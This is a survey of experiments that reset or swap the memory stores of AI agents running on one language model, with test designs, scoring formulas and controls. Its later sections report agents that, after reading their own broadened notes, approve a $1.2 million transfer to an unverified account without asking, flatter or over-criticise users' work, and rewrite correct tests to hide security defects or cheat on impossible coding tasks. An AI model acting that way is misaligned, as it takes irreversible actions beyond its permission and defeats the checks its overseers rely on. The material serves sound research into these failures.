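# Memory-swap and context-reset tests of differences between copies of a language model

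## Identical copies, separate memories and the claim under test

Memory-swap and context-reset tests are experiments on AI agents that run on the same language model. Such agents can come to behave differently after working separately, each with its own stored memory. In a reset test, an experimenter restarts an agent without its accumulated memory. In a swap test, the experimenter exchanges the memories of two agents. The experimenter then checks which habits disappear, which stay and which move to the other agent. The results matter to anyone who runs several copies of one model and treats them as separate workers or judges. If the differences between copies are stored in a text file, anyone with access to the file can erase or duplicate them.

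### What two copies share and where they can differ

Suppose a company starts two copies of a coding agent on the same day with the same instructions. One works on a payments service and the other on a photo app. After a month, the payments agent runs every test before it commits a change and asks before it touches the database, while the photo agent commits changes and fixes problems afterward.

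Both copies run on the same weights, the numbers set during training that define the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) writes a model as a function, y = LM(c), which takes a context c and returns an output y. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output. Its length is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of words.

A language model keeps no record of earlier calls. If a payments agent can report on Tuesday what happened on Monday, software has added that information to its context. This software, called the harness, also runs the tools and saves the memory. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. An agent is therefore a model together with the software, instructions, tools and memory that let it act over many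 steps. Two agents with the same weights and harness can still differ in at least six ways.

| What can differ | In the coding example | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt (fixed opening instructions) | The same for both on day one, until someone edits it | The start of the context |
| Memory store | A note that the payments tests need a local database | Files or a database that outlast the session |
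| Conversation history | This morning's exchange with a developer | The current context, until the session ends |
| Files and accounts | The repository, its automatic checks, the agent's login rights | The machines and services the agent works on |
| Other agents' expectations | A reviewing agent sends all database questions to one copy | The memory stores of the other agents |
| Random sampling | One copy happens to try a different fix first | Nowhere, unless something records the result |

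When Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) archive an agent's full state in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, they save the items in the first three rows. The items in the other rows remain in the agent's environment, and a coding agent has many of them after a month of work.

Persona prompts and memory stores are also harder to separate than a table makes them look, because a persona prompt that an agent can rewrite becomes part of its memory. OpenClaw, an open-source platform for long-running agents, defines each agent by a folder of text files, including SOUL.md for personality, AGENTS.md for operating rules and MEMORY.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) varied SOUL.md alone in one experiment and AGENTS.md alone in another, on a fixed model. It did not allow any agent to rewrite its own SOUL.md,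 to prevent personality drift.

### How memory gets written and read back

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Slightly simplified, the loop has two lines:

action = π(input, R(memory, input), goals)

new memory = U(memory, input, action, feedback)

Here π is the model with its instructions, R is the routine that reads from the store, and U is the routine that writes to it, merges entries and deletes them. The agent's actions determine what enters the store, and the store shapes its next actions. Du points out that one bad entry can therefore affect many later steps. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that a certain software interface always fails with a certain parameter. The resulting habit of avoiding that call can be traced to a single sentence in a file, and it keeps the agent from seeing the evidence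 that would correct it.

The simplest form of memory is the raw transcript. The harness leaves the whole conversation in the context, and the model rereads it at every step. When the context fills up, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier context with a summary so that the session can continue. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has the model summarise the history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs, and then continues with the summary and the five most recently used files. Du warns that repeated summarising loses rare details. An instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but be gone by the third. The payments agent could lose its caution this way even if nobody deleted anything.

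Every Claude Code session starts with a fresh context, but knowledge can carry over through instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself from corrections and preferences. Each project has its own directory of notes, so the two copies in the example would build up separate memories even on one machine. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, MEMORY.md, whichever is less. It deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, which are plain text that the user can edit or remove.

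For larger stores, the harness or the agent looks up a few records relevant to the task and adds only those to the context. Claude Code, for example, opens its more detailed note files only when it needs them. Other systems convert each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and fetch the closest matches to the task. OpenAI's *Memories*, the guide to this feature in its coding agent Codex, describes a mixed arrangement in which a background process condenses earlier conversations into files and the harness inserts them into future sessions. Separate settings control whether new conversations are used to build the memory and whether the agent can read it.

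In all these designs, stored text affects the model only once it is in the context. A warning on line 300 of MEMORY.md has no effect in a session where the model doesn't read that far, and it can stay in the file for weeks without the model ever reading it.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

Language models usually pick each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, so an output is a draw from a probability distribution:

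output ~ p(output | context, weights)

If two copies have the same weights and read the same context, they sample their outputs from the same distribution. Any lasting difference between copies with the same weights must therefore come from what they read, either from the text that the harness assembles or from the surroundings that supply it, such as the repository, the tools and the other agents. This is the weak claim, and it needs no experiment because it follows from the weights being fixed. It assumes that the weights stayed fixed, which an outside customer cannot take for granted over a month if the provider may replace the model without changing its name.

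Randomness can make repeated runs of the same model differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software problems, repeating each set-up ten times. Repeated runs typically diverged within the first one per cent of their tokens, even at temperature 0, the setting at which the model should always take the most likely token. In one case, two runs working on how Django, a web framework, handles page numbering produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run chose to "search" for the relevant code and the other to "check" the source. The first run looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

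Identical set-ups can give different outputs even at temperature 0, where sampling adds no randomness. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes this unintended randomness from the intended randomness of sampling. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the other requests in the batch slightly alter the numbers that the model computes. Successive requests may also run on different processors. The output therefore depends slightly on how the hardware runs each request. These effects favour neither copy in the long run, so they are a poor explanation for a habit that one copy shows for weeks and the other never shows.

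Chance can still start a lasting difference if something preserves the result. Bjarnason and colleagues compared independent runs, so any difference between two runs ended with them. If the failed run had belonged to an agent with a memory store, the agent might have saved a note about Django, and its next session would have started from that note. The weak claim still holds in this case because the difference is now in the input.

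It does not apply to agents that update their own weights as they work. Du treats these as a separate family with "parametric" memory, and they are not discussed further here.

The strong claim is that habits and roles move with the memory store, even when nothing else does. If this is true, the photo agent should start running every test and asking about the database once it has the payments agent's notes.

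That could easily turn out false. Perhaps the payments repository has an automatic check that rejects untested changes, and the payments agent is cautious mostly because of those rejections. Its notes would then have little effect in a repository without the check. Its role as the one to ask about databases may depend on the reviewing agent, which will keep sending questions to the same address whichever notes are used there. A strongly worded persona prompt might also outweigh the notes. The claim can be true for one habit and false for another, or only partly true. The weak claim is equally compatible with a difference in the notes, the repository or the reviewing agent, so experiments are needed to tell them apart.

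### Two groups of agents that grew apart

Researchers saw agents running on the same model diverge before they had tests to explain why. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, placed ten agents at random on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. All ten used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and started with no personality or memory. At each of 100 steps, an agent sent a message to any others within five cells, rewrote a summary of its situation, which was its only memory, and then moved one cell or stayed put. The agents' prompts differed only in their names, coordinates, summaries and received messages.

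The agents' summaries grew distinct from one another, while their messages clustered around a few shared topics. Several agents often chose to stay where they were, and two seldom did. The researchers also gave each agent the Myers-Briggs test, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. At the start, nine agents tested as INFJ and one as INTJ. After 100 steps, the ten agents tested as five different types, with four agents sharing the most common one.

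The personality result is the weaker part of this evidence. On three of the test's four scales, the agents began close to the midpoint, where a few changed answers are enough to change the assigned type. One agent already differed in type from the rest at step 0, when every memory was empty and only its name and position set its prompt apart. A control condition is more informative. When Takata and colleagues cut the message range to zero, fewer types emerged and the agents rarely stayed in place, which suggests that conversation contributed to both the variety of types and the tendency to stay. But the agents kept their summaries in that condition too, and in no condition did anyone empty a summary or give it to another agent. When the agents took the final test, their prompts contained a name, a pair of coordinates and a summary. The summary is the obvious candidate for the source of their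 differences, but the study did not test this. In a follow-up, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the same researchers observed agents taking on different roles in a classic problem about whether to visit a bar that may be too crowded.

A more recent case ran for much longer and under far less controlled conditions. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) built six agents on OpenClaw and gave them long-term memory, internet access and a budget, but no assigned task. Over about twelve weeks ending in mid-June 2026, the agents wrote essays, composed music, ran websites and talked to each other and to people on the chat service Discord.

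To find out whether the six were becoming individuals, the researchers took the text that each agent wrote without an incoming message and mapped it to points, with similar meanings close together. They then computed a silhouette score, which compares how close a text lies to others by the same agent with how close it lies to those of the nearest other agent. A score of zero means that the agents' texts overlap, and a score near 1 means that they form tight, separate clusters. For the text written without an incoming message, the score began near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. For the Discord conversations, it remained near zero throughout, so the agents' chat did not distinguish them by this measure. Because the score is based on content, a high score shows that the agents wrote about different things, not necessarily that they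 differed in character.

These agents did not start alike, however. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT 5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B, and they joined at different times. The weak claim therefore does not cover the whole group, since different weights may account for part of the gap between agents on different models. Comparing agents within the two pairs that shared a model would avoid this problem, but the published score pools all six. Different models alone would not obviously produce a score that starts near zero and climbs, but newcomers on other models could raise the score as they arrive.

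The researchers also changed the agents' instructions partway through the rise. OpenClaw's default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant and told it to have no independent goals. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed both passages and described the agent as artificial life instead. They also relabelled the speakers in the transcripts that the agents reread, from Assistant and User to Self and Other. Self-initiated activity then rose steeply, and the silhouette score measures self-initiated text. The same change to all six agents cannot by itself make them differ, but it could have exposed differences that the assistant wording had hidden. Later changes included a daily allowance of $15 from 9 May and a rework of the agents' inputs. Masumori and colleagues call the work observational and acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate what emerged from what the new wording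 caused.

A cleaner run of the same kind would still not show where the differences were stored, because everything attached to an agent changes together. The OpenLife agent sami became the one the others addressed most. By then it had its own memory and self-description, a website, a record of past exchanges and five other agents used to writing to it. All of these were unique to sami for the whole period, so no analysis of the logs can separate their effects. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) makes a related criticism of Takata and colleagues and similar studies, that they establish individuality by observation and leave the mechanism implicit.

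The payments agent presents the same problem on a smaller scale. Its caution may come from a line in its notes, from the repository's automatic checks or from a reviewing agent that expects it to be careful. The same month of logs fits all three explanations. The only way to distinguish between these explanations is to change one component and leave the others alone, for instance by deleting the notes or giving them to the photo agent.

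## How reset and swap tests are designed and scored

An agent changes while it works, and every question it answers becomes part of its context. To compare one version of an agent with another, experimenters therefore work on copies. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Save the agent's full state at a chosen moment, called a checkpoint. The state includes the persona prompt, the memory store, the conversation history and the model settings.
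2. Make several copies of the saved state and leave at least one of them unedited.
3. Change one component in each of the other copies, for instance by emptying the memory store.
4. Give all the copies the same tasks, or let them continue in the world where the agent was working, and compare what they do.

In an offline test, the copy works apart from the original, and the experimenter discards it afterward. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) test coding sessions this way so that one measurement cannot influence the next. With a coding agent, the experimenter also has to restore the repository for each copy, or the second copy would find the first one's work.

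Offline tests give every copy identical tasks, but they leave out the other agents. Only a live continuation can show whether the reviewing agent keeps sending its database questions to the payments agent after a swap. A live continuation is harder to interpret, though, because the edited agent changes what the others write, which changes what it reads next, so a whole day of activity counts as a single run. Alisch and colleagues used both methods.

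### Removing a memory and moving one

| Test | What the experimenter does | What a change in behaviour can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes one component, here the memory store | The store contributes to the habit |
| Reset | Restarts the agent without its accumulated context or memory | Something in the accumulated text contributes |
| Transplant | Gives one agent (the recipient) the memory or history of another (the donor) | The donor's text can shift this recipient |
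| Swap | Makes a transplant in both directions | Whether the shift works both ways |

Removing a memory tests whether a habit depends on it, and transplanting the memory into another copy tests whether it is enough to produce the habit. Suppose the payments agent loses its notes and still runs every test, because the repository rejects untested changes. The notes were not needed there, but they might still make the photo agent run its tests. Conversely, a note that reads "follow the checklist in the repository" may be necessary for the payments agent's habit but useless in a repository without the checklist. Whether a memory is enough always depends on the recipient's weights, tools and surroundings.

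Most habits are also matters of degree, so removing a memory rarely eliminates a behaviour. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how stored facts about a user distort a chat assistant's answers. One failure it measured was sycophancy, meaning unwarranted agreement with the user's beliefs. With the memories removed, the average failure rate across five models was still about 30%. Some of this may come from the scoring, because the grading model saw the user's memories in both conditions and could mark an answer as agreeing with a belief that the answering model had never read.

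One way to score a reset is to divide the level of a behaviour after the reset by its level before. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) used this ratio, called retention, in 200 interviews with chat models. The questions and their order were the same in every interview, but in half of them the model could see the whole conversation, and in the other half each question started a new conversation. The ratio works well for behaviours that memory increases. If memory suppresses a behaviour, a successful reset gives a value above 1, which is easy to misread as more than complete retention.

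### The transfer index

For transplants, the natural measure is how far the recipient moves toward the donor:

transfer index = (recipient after transplant − recipient's baseline) / (donor's baseline − recipient's baseline)

The baselines are the two agents' rates with their own memories. An index of 0 means the recipient's rate did not change, and 1 means it now matches the donor's. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to histories passed between different models.

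A negative index means the recipient's behavior moved away from the donor's. This could happen if a cautious agent received a careless agent's notes, read about the resulting breakages and became even more cautious. An index above 1 means the recipient's behavior moved toward the donor's and went past it. For example, the donor might have skipped review only for small changes, while the recipient read the donor's note about this and skipped review for every change.

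The index can also be extreme because the two baselines are close together. If the recipient's baseline is 50% and the donor's is 52%, a chance result of 55% gives an index of 2.5, and a chance result of 47% gives −1.5. If the baselines are equal, the index is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Researchers therefore set a minimum gap between the baselines. Choi and colleagues leave out a comparison if the baselines differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, or by no more than 0.04. Even with a similar rule, Alisch and colleagues obtained an index of 4.7 for one agent's message rate, so reports should include the original rates alongside the index.

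The minimum gap limits the index to behaviours on which the two agents already differed. A missing index therefore does not mean that the recipient ignored the memory, because the donor's memory may be full of advice that the recipient would have followed anyway. *The Compliance Trap* (2026), a study of web agents, describes helpful memories as often redundant in this way. On tasks where the agents only weakly preferred one strategy, they adopted the advice in conflicting memories 25 to 41 percentage points more often than the advice in helpful ones.

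### An invented example

Suppose agents A and B run on the same weights and harness but have different persona prompts. An experimenter gives copies of each the same 100 proposed code changes in fresh sessions and counts how often they request a review.

| Copy | Changes on which it requests review |
|---|---|
| A with its own memory | 80% |
| B with its own memory | 20% |
| A after a reset | 50% |
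| B after a reset | 50% |
| A with B's memory | 35% |

The transfer index is (35 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.75, so A moved three quarters of the way to B. The reset also removed the whole gap of 60 percentage points, so the difference between the agents on these tasks depended on their stored text. Without that text, their persona prompts made no difference to how often they requested a review.

The index of 0.75 measures how closely A resembles B after the transplant, but it overstates the effect of B's notes because it also includes the effect of removing A's own. After a reset, A requests review on 50% of changes, which already gives an index of 0.5 although A has received nothing from B. Of the 45 points that A fell in the transplant, 30 came from losing its own notes, and the other 15, from the reset level of 50% down to 35%, came from gaining B's. The same notes lower B's rate by 30 points,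 so they have half as much effect on A as on B.

If the 100 changes count as independent cases, a 95% confidence interval for the index runs from about 0.56 to 0.94. With only 20 changes, it would run from about 0.33 to 1.17, which is too wide to distinguish partial from complete transfer. The result does not extend to other habits, such as running tests, or to other pairs of agents. It also does not show whether A needed B's notes in particular, since another agent's notes might have brought it to 35% too.

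### Crossing persona with memory

A two-by-two design tests every combination of two personas and two memories. The example still lacks one combination, a copy with B's persona and A's memory. Suppose this copy requests review on 65% of changes.

| | A's memory | B's memory |
|---|---|---|
| A's persona | 80% | 35% |
| B's persona | 65% | 20% |

Replacing A's memory with B's lowers the rate by 45 points under either persona, while replacing A's persona with B's lowers it by 15 points with either memory. Memory looks like the larger influence and persona like a smaller, separate one. If swapping the memory had lowered the rate by 45 points under one persona and by 10 under the other, memory and persona would interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the other.

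The reset results change this reading. With empty memory stores, both personas had the same rate, 50%, so the persona prompts did not have a separate 15-point effect. Relative to that rate, A's notes raise A's rate by 30 points and B's by 15, and B's notes lower B's rate by 30 points and A's by 15. Each agent responds twice as strongly to its own notes as to the other's. The four combinations would not have shown this without a third column for empty memory.

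Such a pattern would not be surprising, because an agent's persona influences what it writes down. If a user waits two days for a review of an urgent fix, one agent might record the delay, while another, whose prompt tells it to keep work moving, might write that the user dislikes reviews. Transplanting the second note moves the writer's interpretation along with the event. Alisch and colleagues make the same point about their agents and treat persona and memory as coupled. A large memory effect in a two-by-two design may therefore include some influence from the donor's persona, which shaped the notes.

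Researchers can partly separate the two by varying the form of the memory. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave models fresh sessions with no memory, with the raw transcript of an earlier interaction, or with a note the same model had written about that interaction. Both the transcript and the note come from the same events, so any difference between their effects comes from how the model wrote the note. But the transcript still contains the agent's own replies, so a stricter version would give both personas an identical record of events and have each write its own notes from it.

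### Controls

The simplest control is an untouched copy, restored from the same checkpoint and run alongside the edited one. It shows the effect of saving and restarting alone. If the untouched copy of A requested review on only 70% of changes, 70% would be the right baseline and the index would fall to 0.70. In a live test, the donor also needs an untouched copy, since its behaviour may change during the same hours. Running the copies at the same time also guards against a provider replacing the model between conditions.

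Each condition also needs repeated runs, because two unedited copies of A will not request review on exactly the same changes. Any effect of an edit has to be compared with how much unedited copies differ from each other. If they often differ by eight points, a ten-point shift after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it.

Emptying a memory store shortens the context, and a transplant can lengthen it. Length alone can alter a model's output, so experimenters use filler to keep the length the same. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with a short neutral text. In a second condition, it repeated that text until it was as long as each original reply. Comparing the two neutral versions measures the effect of length, and comparing the long neutral version with the original measures the effect of content. The comparison covered 264 paired cases.

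Filler can affect a model's answers too, though. *AMEL* (2026) compared how models judged pieces of code after either balanced yes-or-no judgements on other items or filler without any judgements. The filler shifted the later judgements by roughly a quarter as much as the earlier judgements did on one model, and two fifths as much on another. A test with both filler and an empty context can measure the filler's effect.

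The most informative control for a transplant is the memory of an unrelated agent. Suppose agent C requests review on 60% of changes. If A also drops to 35% with C's memory, B's notes did not move A toward B in particular, and perhaps any unfamiliar notes make A less careful. Using several donors makes the test stronger, because the agents given the most cautious donors' memories should end up the most cautious.

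Pulipaka and colleagues ran a control of this kind on 50 test questions, replacing the stored facts with randomly chosen ones from other questions. Sycophancy rates, which had ranged from 59% to 100% across models, fell to between 6% and 42%, so the content of the memories mattered. The size of the drop is less informative, because the researchers had built the benchmark by searching for combinations of memory and question that made models fail, and random replacements would break up those combinations.

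Ding and colleagues got the opposite result for the tone of models' answers. Text from an unrelated coding session shifted the tone about as much as text from the real session did. A shift like that may be large and repeatable even if no habit has transferred from one agent to another.

How unrelated the control memory should be depends on the question. A recipe collection differs from a coding agent's notes in format, vocabulary and subject, so any of these could explain a difference in results. In *The Compliance Trap*, the control was a helpful memory from a different task on the same website. For A and B, a good control would be another coding agent's notes that are similar in length and style but never mention reviews.

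### Counting cases and choosing what to measure

Agents are cheap to copy, which makes it easy to overcount. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines pseudoreplication as "counting non-independent observations as if they were independent". Testing one pair of agents at ten checkpoints gives ten results, but the memory at the sixth checkpoint contains most of the memory at the fifth. If neighbouring results have a correlation r, then n checkpoints carry about as much information as

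n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. With ten checkpoints and r = 0.2, that is about 6.7, the figure Alisch and colleagues report for their first pair. Even 6.7 independent measurements of one pair would still concern one pair. They later averaged the checkpoints within each of twenty pairs and used the twenty averages as their cases. Since all twenty pairs share a donor, the result generalises better to new recipients than to new donors.

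Repeated answers to the same task cause a similar problem because they share the prompt's topic and difficulty, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out. Counting each answer separately shrinks the standard error by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of repeats, so ten repeats make an interval look about a third as wide as it should be. Ten runs on each of ten code changes are therefore weaker evidence than one run on each of a hundred. To account for this, Pulipaka and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping all the answers to each question together. In live tests, agents that talk to one another also affect each other's results, which is the subject of *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026).

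A poor choice of measure can undermine even a well-counted experiment. Suppose B's notes include the sentence "I rarely ask for review". A copy of A given those notes may repeat the sentence in a questionnaire and still request review as often as before. The questionnaire would then measure whether the model can read its notes. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a mismatch between how models describe themselves and how they act, so a change in questionnaire answers needs support from recorded actions. Liang and colleagues, for example, counted how often an agent took an irreversible action without first asking the user or running a check.

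Reading the notes cannot replace observing behaviour either. Liang and colleagues rated how far each note broadened the user's original instruction, but the ratings did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely.

### Results that would count against the strong claim

If A and B still differed clearly more than identical copies do after losing their memories, that would be evidence against the strong claim that habits and roles move with the memory store. The cause would then have to be in their persona prompts, tools or surroundings. If the difference survived removal of the memory store alone but disappeared after a full reset, the likely cause would be the conversation history.

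A transfer index near 0 across many donors and recipients would be more direct evidence against the claim, provided the recipients read the transplanted text. If the harness never loads the relevant note, the habit cannot transfer. A high index would not support the claim if unrelated memories shifted recipients just as far in the same direction, or if only questionnaire answers changed.

Roles need a separate test in a live world, because swapping memories could give the photo agent the payments agent's way of handling database questions without changing which agent the reviewing agent sends those questions to.

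## Adding and removing memory

An ablation compares the same model with and without a memory, so any difference beyond chance comes from the memory. Liang and colleagues made many such comparisons with five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find out whether ordinary, well-meant sessions could leave memories that do harm in later sessions.

### From a deleted file to a payment run

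The first experiment began with 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused development token. When the agent asked the user to confirm, the user pushed back with one of six replies, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Pairing each chore with each reply gave 120 sessions per model, and the user's permission was reasonable in all of them.

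Liang and colleagues then gave the memory to fresh sessions of the same model and tested them on 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 of these, split evenly between coding and everyday life, inspecting the situation revealed a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, nobody was available to ask, but an optional check would have exposed the problem. A judge model gave the chores a median stakes rating of 2 out of 10 and the test tasks a median of 9. Every condition included an instruction to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

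Each task ran without memory, with the raw transcript of a chore, or with a note about that chore. The harness placed the transcript or note before the task, so the agent could not miss it.

In one example, Sonnet-4.6 had deleted some benchmark results and written a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, a user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. The agent applied the configuration without comment in all ten runs with the note, but questioned the account in all ten runs without it.

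The table shows how often each model acted without asking in the 100 everyday-life tasks where it should have asked.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus-4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet-5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus-4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable-5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Across all 300 tasks, Sonnet-4.6 and Opus-4.7 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time without memory. With notes, the rates were 66% to 81% for Sonnet-4.6 and 35% to 58% for Opus-4.7, depending on the type of task. These ranges include the tasks with an optional check, so when a user had asked not to be interrupted, the agent also skipped checks it could have run without the user.

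All the notes came from coding tasks, but they had about as large an effect in everyday situations. Each model's rates in the two domains were within nine percentage points of each other. A note about deleting benchmark results led Sonnet-4.6 to cancel a care visit at which a patient was due to receive glaucoma drops.

Transcripts had a weaker effect than notes on most tasks, although they contained the same exchange with the user. For Sonnet-4.6 and Opus-4.7, notes usually led to 1.1 to 4.3 times as many unsafe actions as transcripts, perhaps because a note reads more like a rule than a record of one occasion does. The exception was a group of 47 tasks in which the agent worked through a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of them harmful. On these tasks, Sonnet-4.6's rate of unsafe actions was about 83% with either kind of memory. Liang and colleagues could not explain this because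 batch tasks differ from the others in several ways.

*Recalling Too Well* found a similar gap with three commercial memory systems, which produced two to four times as much sycophancy on science questions as plain chat history did.

### Too broad when written or too broad when read

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a harmless session can lead to a harmful action. In write-time overgeneralization, the agent writes a note that covers more situations than the user's instruction did. In read-time overgeneralization, the agent applies a memory to situations it does not cover.

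Their minimal example assumes that acting without asking is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in all others. Here c₀ could be the clean-up of old files. The agent can keep this context in its note or drop it:

full note = (act, c₀)

short note = (act, any context)

An agent that follows the short note exactly does harm on every task outside c₀. Its rate of harmful actions is therefore P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a task x lies outside c₀, compared with zero if it follows the full note exactly. If three in ten later tasks are not clean-ups, the rate is 30%. The remembered action is still correct for clean-ups, and the harm comes only from the missing condition, so this is pure write-time overgeneralization. An agent that had the full note but still acted without asking outside c₀ would be overgeneralizing at read time.

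In the experiments, permissions were broadened both when notes were written and when memory was read. A raw transcript keeps the original scope of the user's instruction by definition, so the 34% of unsafe actions that Sonnet-4.6 took with transcripts must have come from how it read them. To examine how notes were written, Liang and colleagues rated the users' instructions and the resulting notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion up to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

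Bad note-writing may not explain all of the 45-point gap between the transcript's 34% and the note's 79%, because agents can also overgeneralize from notes when reading them. Notes at or below the middle level of the scale still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, close to the 86% for notes at the top level. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions on every set of tasks.

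In another version, the user did not mention confirmation but opened with a request to "prioritize speed here". Only 32 of 575 notes tied this priority to the task at hand. With these notes, Sonnet-4.6 still took unsafe actions in 51% to 72% of runs.

### Notes about feedback and failing tests

The same method changed the models' judgement. In one set of sessions, users described a painful event and asked for kindness. In another, they described a setback caused by feedback that had failed to point out errors. The models took notes and later reviewed work that a user said they had done.

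Notes from the requests for kindness made Sonnet-4.6 prefer the user's poem over a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. Notes from the complaints about lax feedback made Opus-4.7 claim to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory. Two copies of one model could therefore drift apart, one toward praise and the other toward fault-finding, because of what each user said during a bad week.

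The third group of experiments involved software tests. In the formation sessions, the code was correct and the test was out of date, so updating the test was the right repair. The agent kept a note across ten such sessions. In the trial that followed, the test was correct and the code was broken, often in a way that weakened security. Agents with notes frequently rewrote the correct test to match the broken code. One rewritten test asserted that a user with an unknown role may delete data.

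Sonnet-5 hid the defect in this way in 3% of runs without memory, 1% with the ten transcripts and 82% with its note. The transcripts, which contained all ten repairs in full, had essentially no effect. For Opus-4.7, the figures were 12%, 9% and 77%. Only Sonnet-4.6 hid the defect more often with transcripts than without memory.

Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. The agents had instructions not to modify the tests. Opus-4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74% when it had notes from the ten legitimate repairs. In one run, it first observed that the new task was unrelated to the pattern in its notes. After a failed submission, it decided that the task did match the pattern and edited the test.

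The effect differed greatly between models. The cheating rate rose by 4 percentage points for Sonnet-4.6, 16 for Sonnet-5 and 19 for Opus-4.7, but only from 18% to 19% for Fable-5, the strongest model. Fable-5's result depends partly on the scoring, which counted any run that reached 300 messages as not cheating. Among runs that finished, its rate rose from 22% to 34%. That comparison is also imperfect because memory changed how many runs finished.

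The small number of notes limits these results more than the number of runs does. The experimenters had only six notes for each model and each number of repair sessions, and reused them across hundreds of runs. Opus-4.8 hid defects in 8% of runs after five repair sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. This rise and fall may only be due to unlucky wording in some of the notes. The large jumps for the other models are harder to explain that way, but the exact percentages would probably change with a new set of notes.

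### Agents that repeat their own records

The notes in these experiments were effectively instructions, but many memory stores contain only a list of past tasks with the agent's answers. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents with such stores, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the harness retrieved one to four similar past tasks and showed them to the model as examples.

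The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation proves little, since similar tasks tend to have similar correct answers. In a better test, the researchers kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. This immediately improved the driving agent's performance, so errors in the stored answers had been affecting its new answers. When the researchers added noise to the driving agent's initial records, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

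Errors can spread because each new answer can become a record in memory. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records, using four versions of an agent that began with the same memory and worked through the same tasks.

| Rule for adding records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| Add everything | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Add what a model judges good | 31% | 37% | 61% |
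| Add only what matches the correct answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

The hospital agent ended up three times as accurate under the strictest rule as under the rule that stored everything. On network attacks, the choice of rule made little difference. The versions of the hospital agent were in effect diverged copies, with the same weights, tasks and starting memory but different rules for what to keep. The strictest rule has the advantage of outside information, because it compares each answer with the correct one as a stand-in for a human reviewer.

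Deleting records from memory could raise or lower an agent's accuracy, depending on how its results were judged. One method deleted a record once the agent had used it several times with poor results. When the method judged results against correct answers, accuracy rose from 39% to 43% on hospital records and from 63% to 68% on network attacks. When it relied on a model's judgement, accuracy on network attacks fell from 61% to 53%, apparently because the model sometimes deleted useful examples. In the 2026 version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues report that an agent's results on later tasks can serve as quality labels for the records it used, without separate labelling.

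Another method deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved. It cut the driving agent's memory from 1,178 records to 467 and left its success rate unchanged at 51%. Two copies could evidently differ in hundreds of stored records and still perform equally well, so comparing their files is a poor way to judge how differently they behave.

### Memories from one world in the tests of another

The records in those stores came from the same kind of task as the new problems. Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Shachi*, tried memories unrelated to the test. They ran GPT-4o-mini agents in two simulations, one with 111 agents posting and replying on a social network and the other with 100 agents working, spending and paying taxes over 240 simulated months. The agents then took tests for 30 cognitive biases, either with their memories of the simulation or with a fresh memory.

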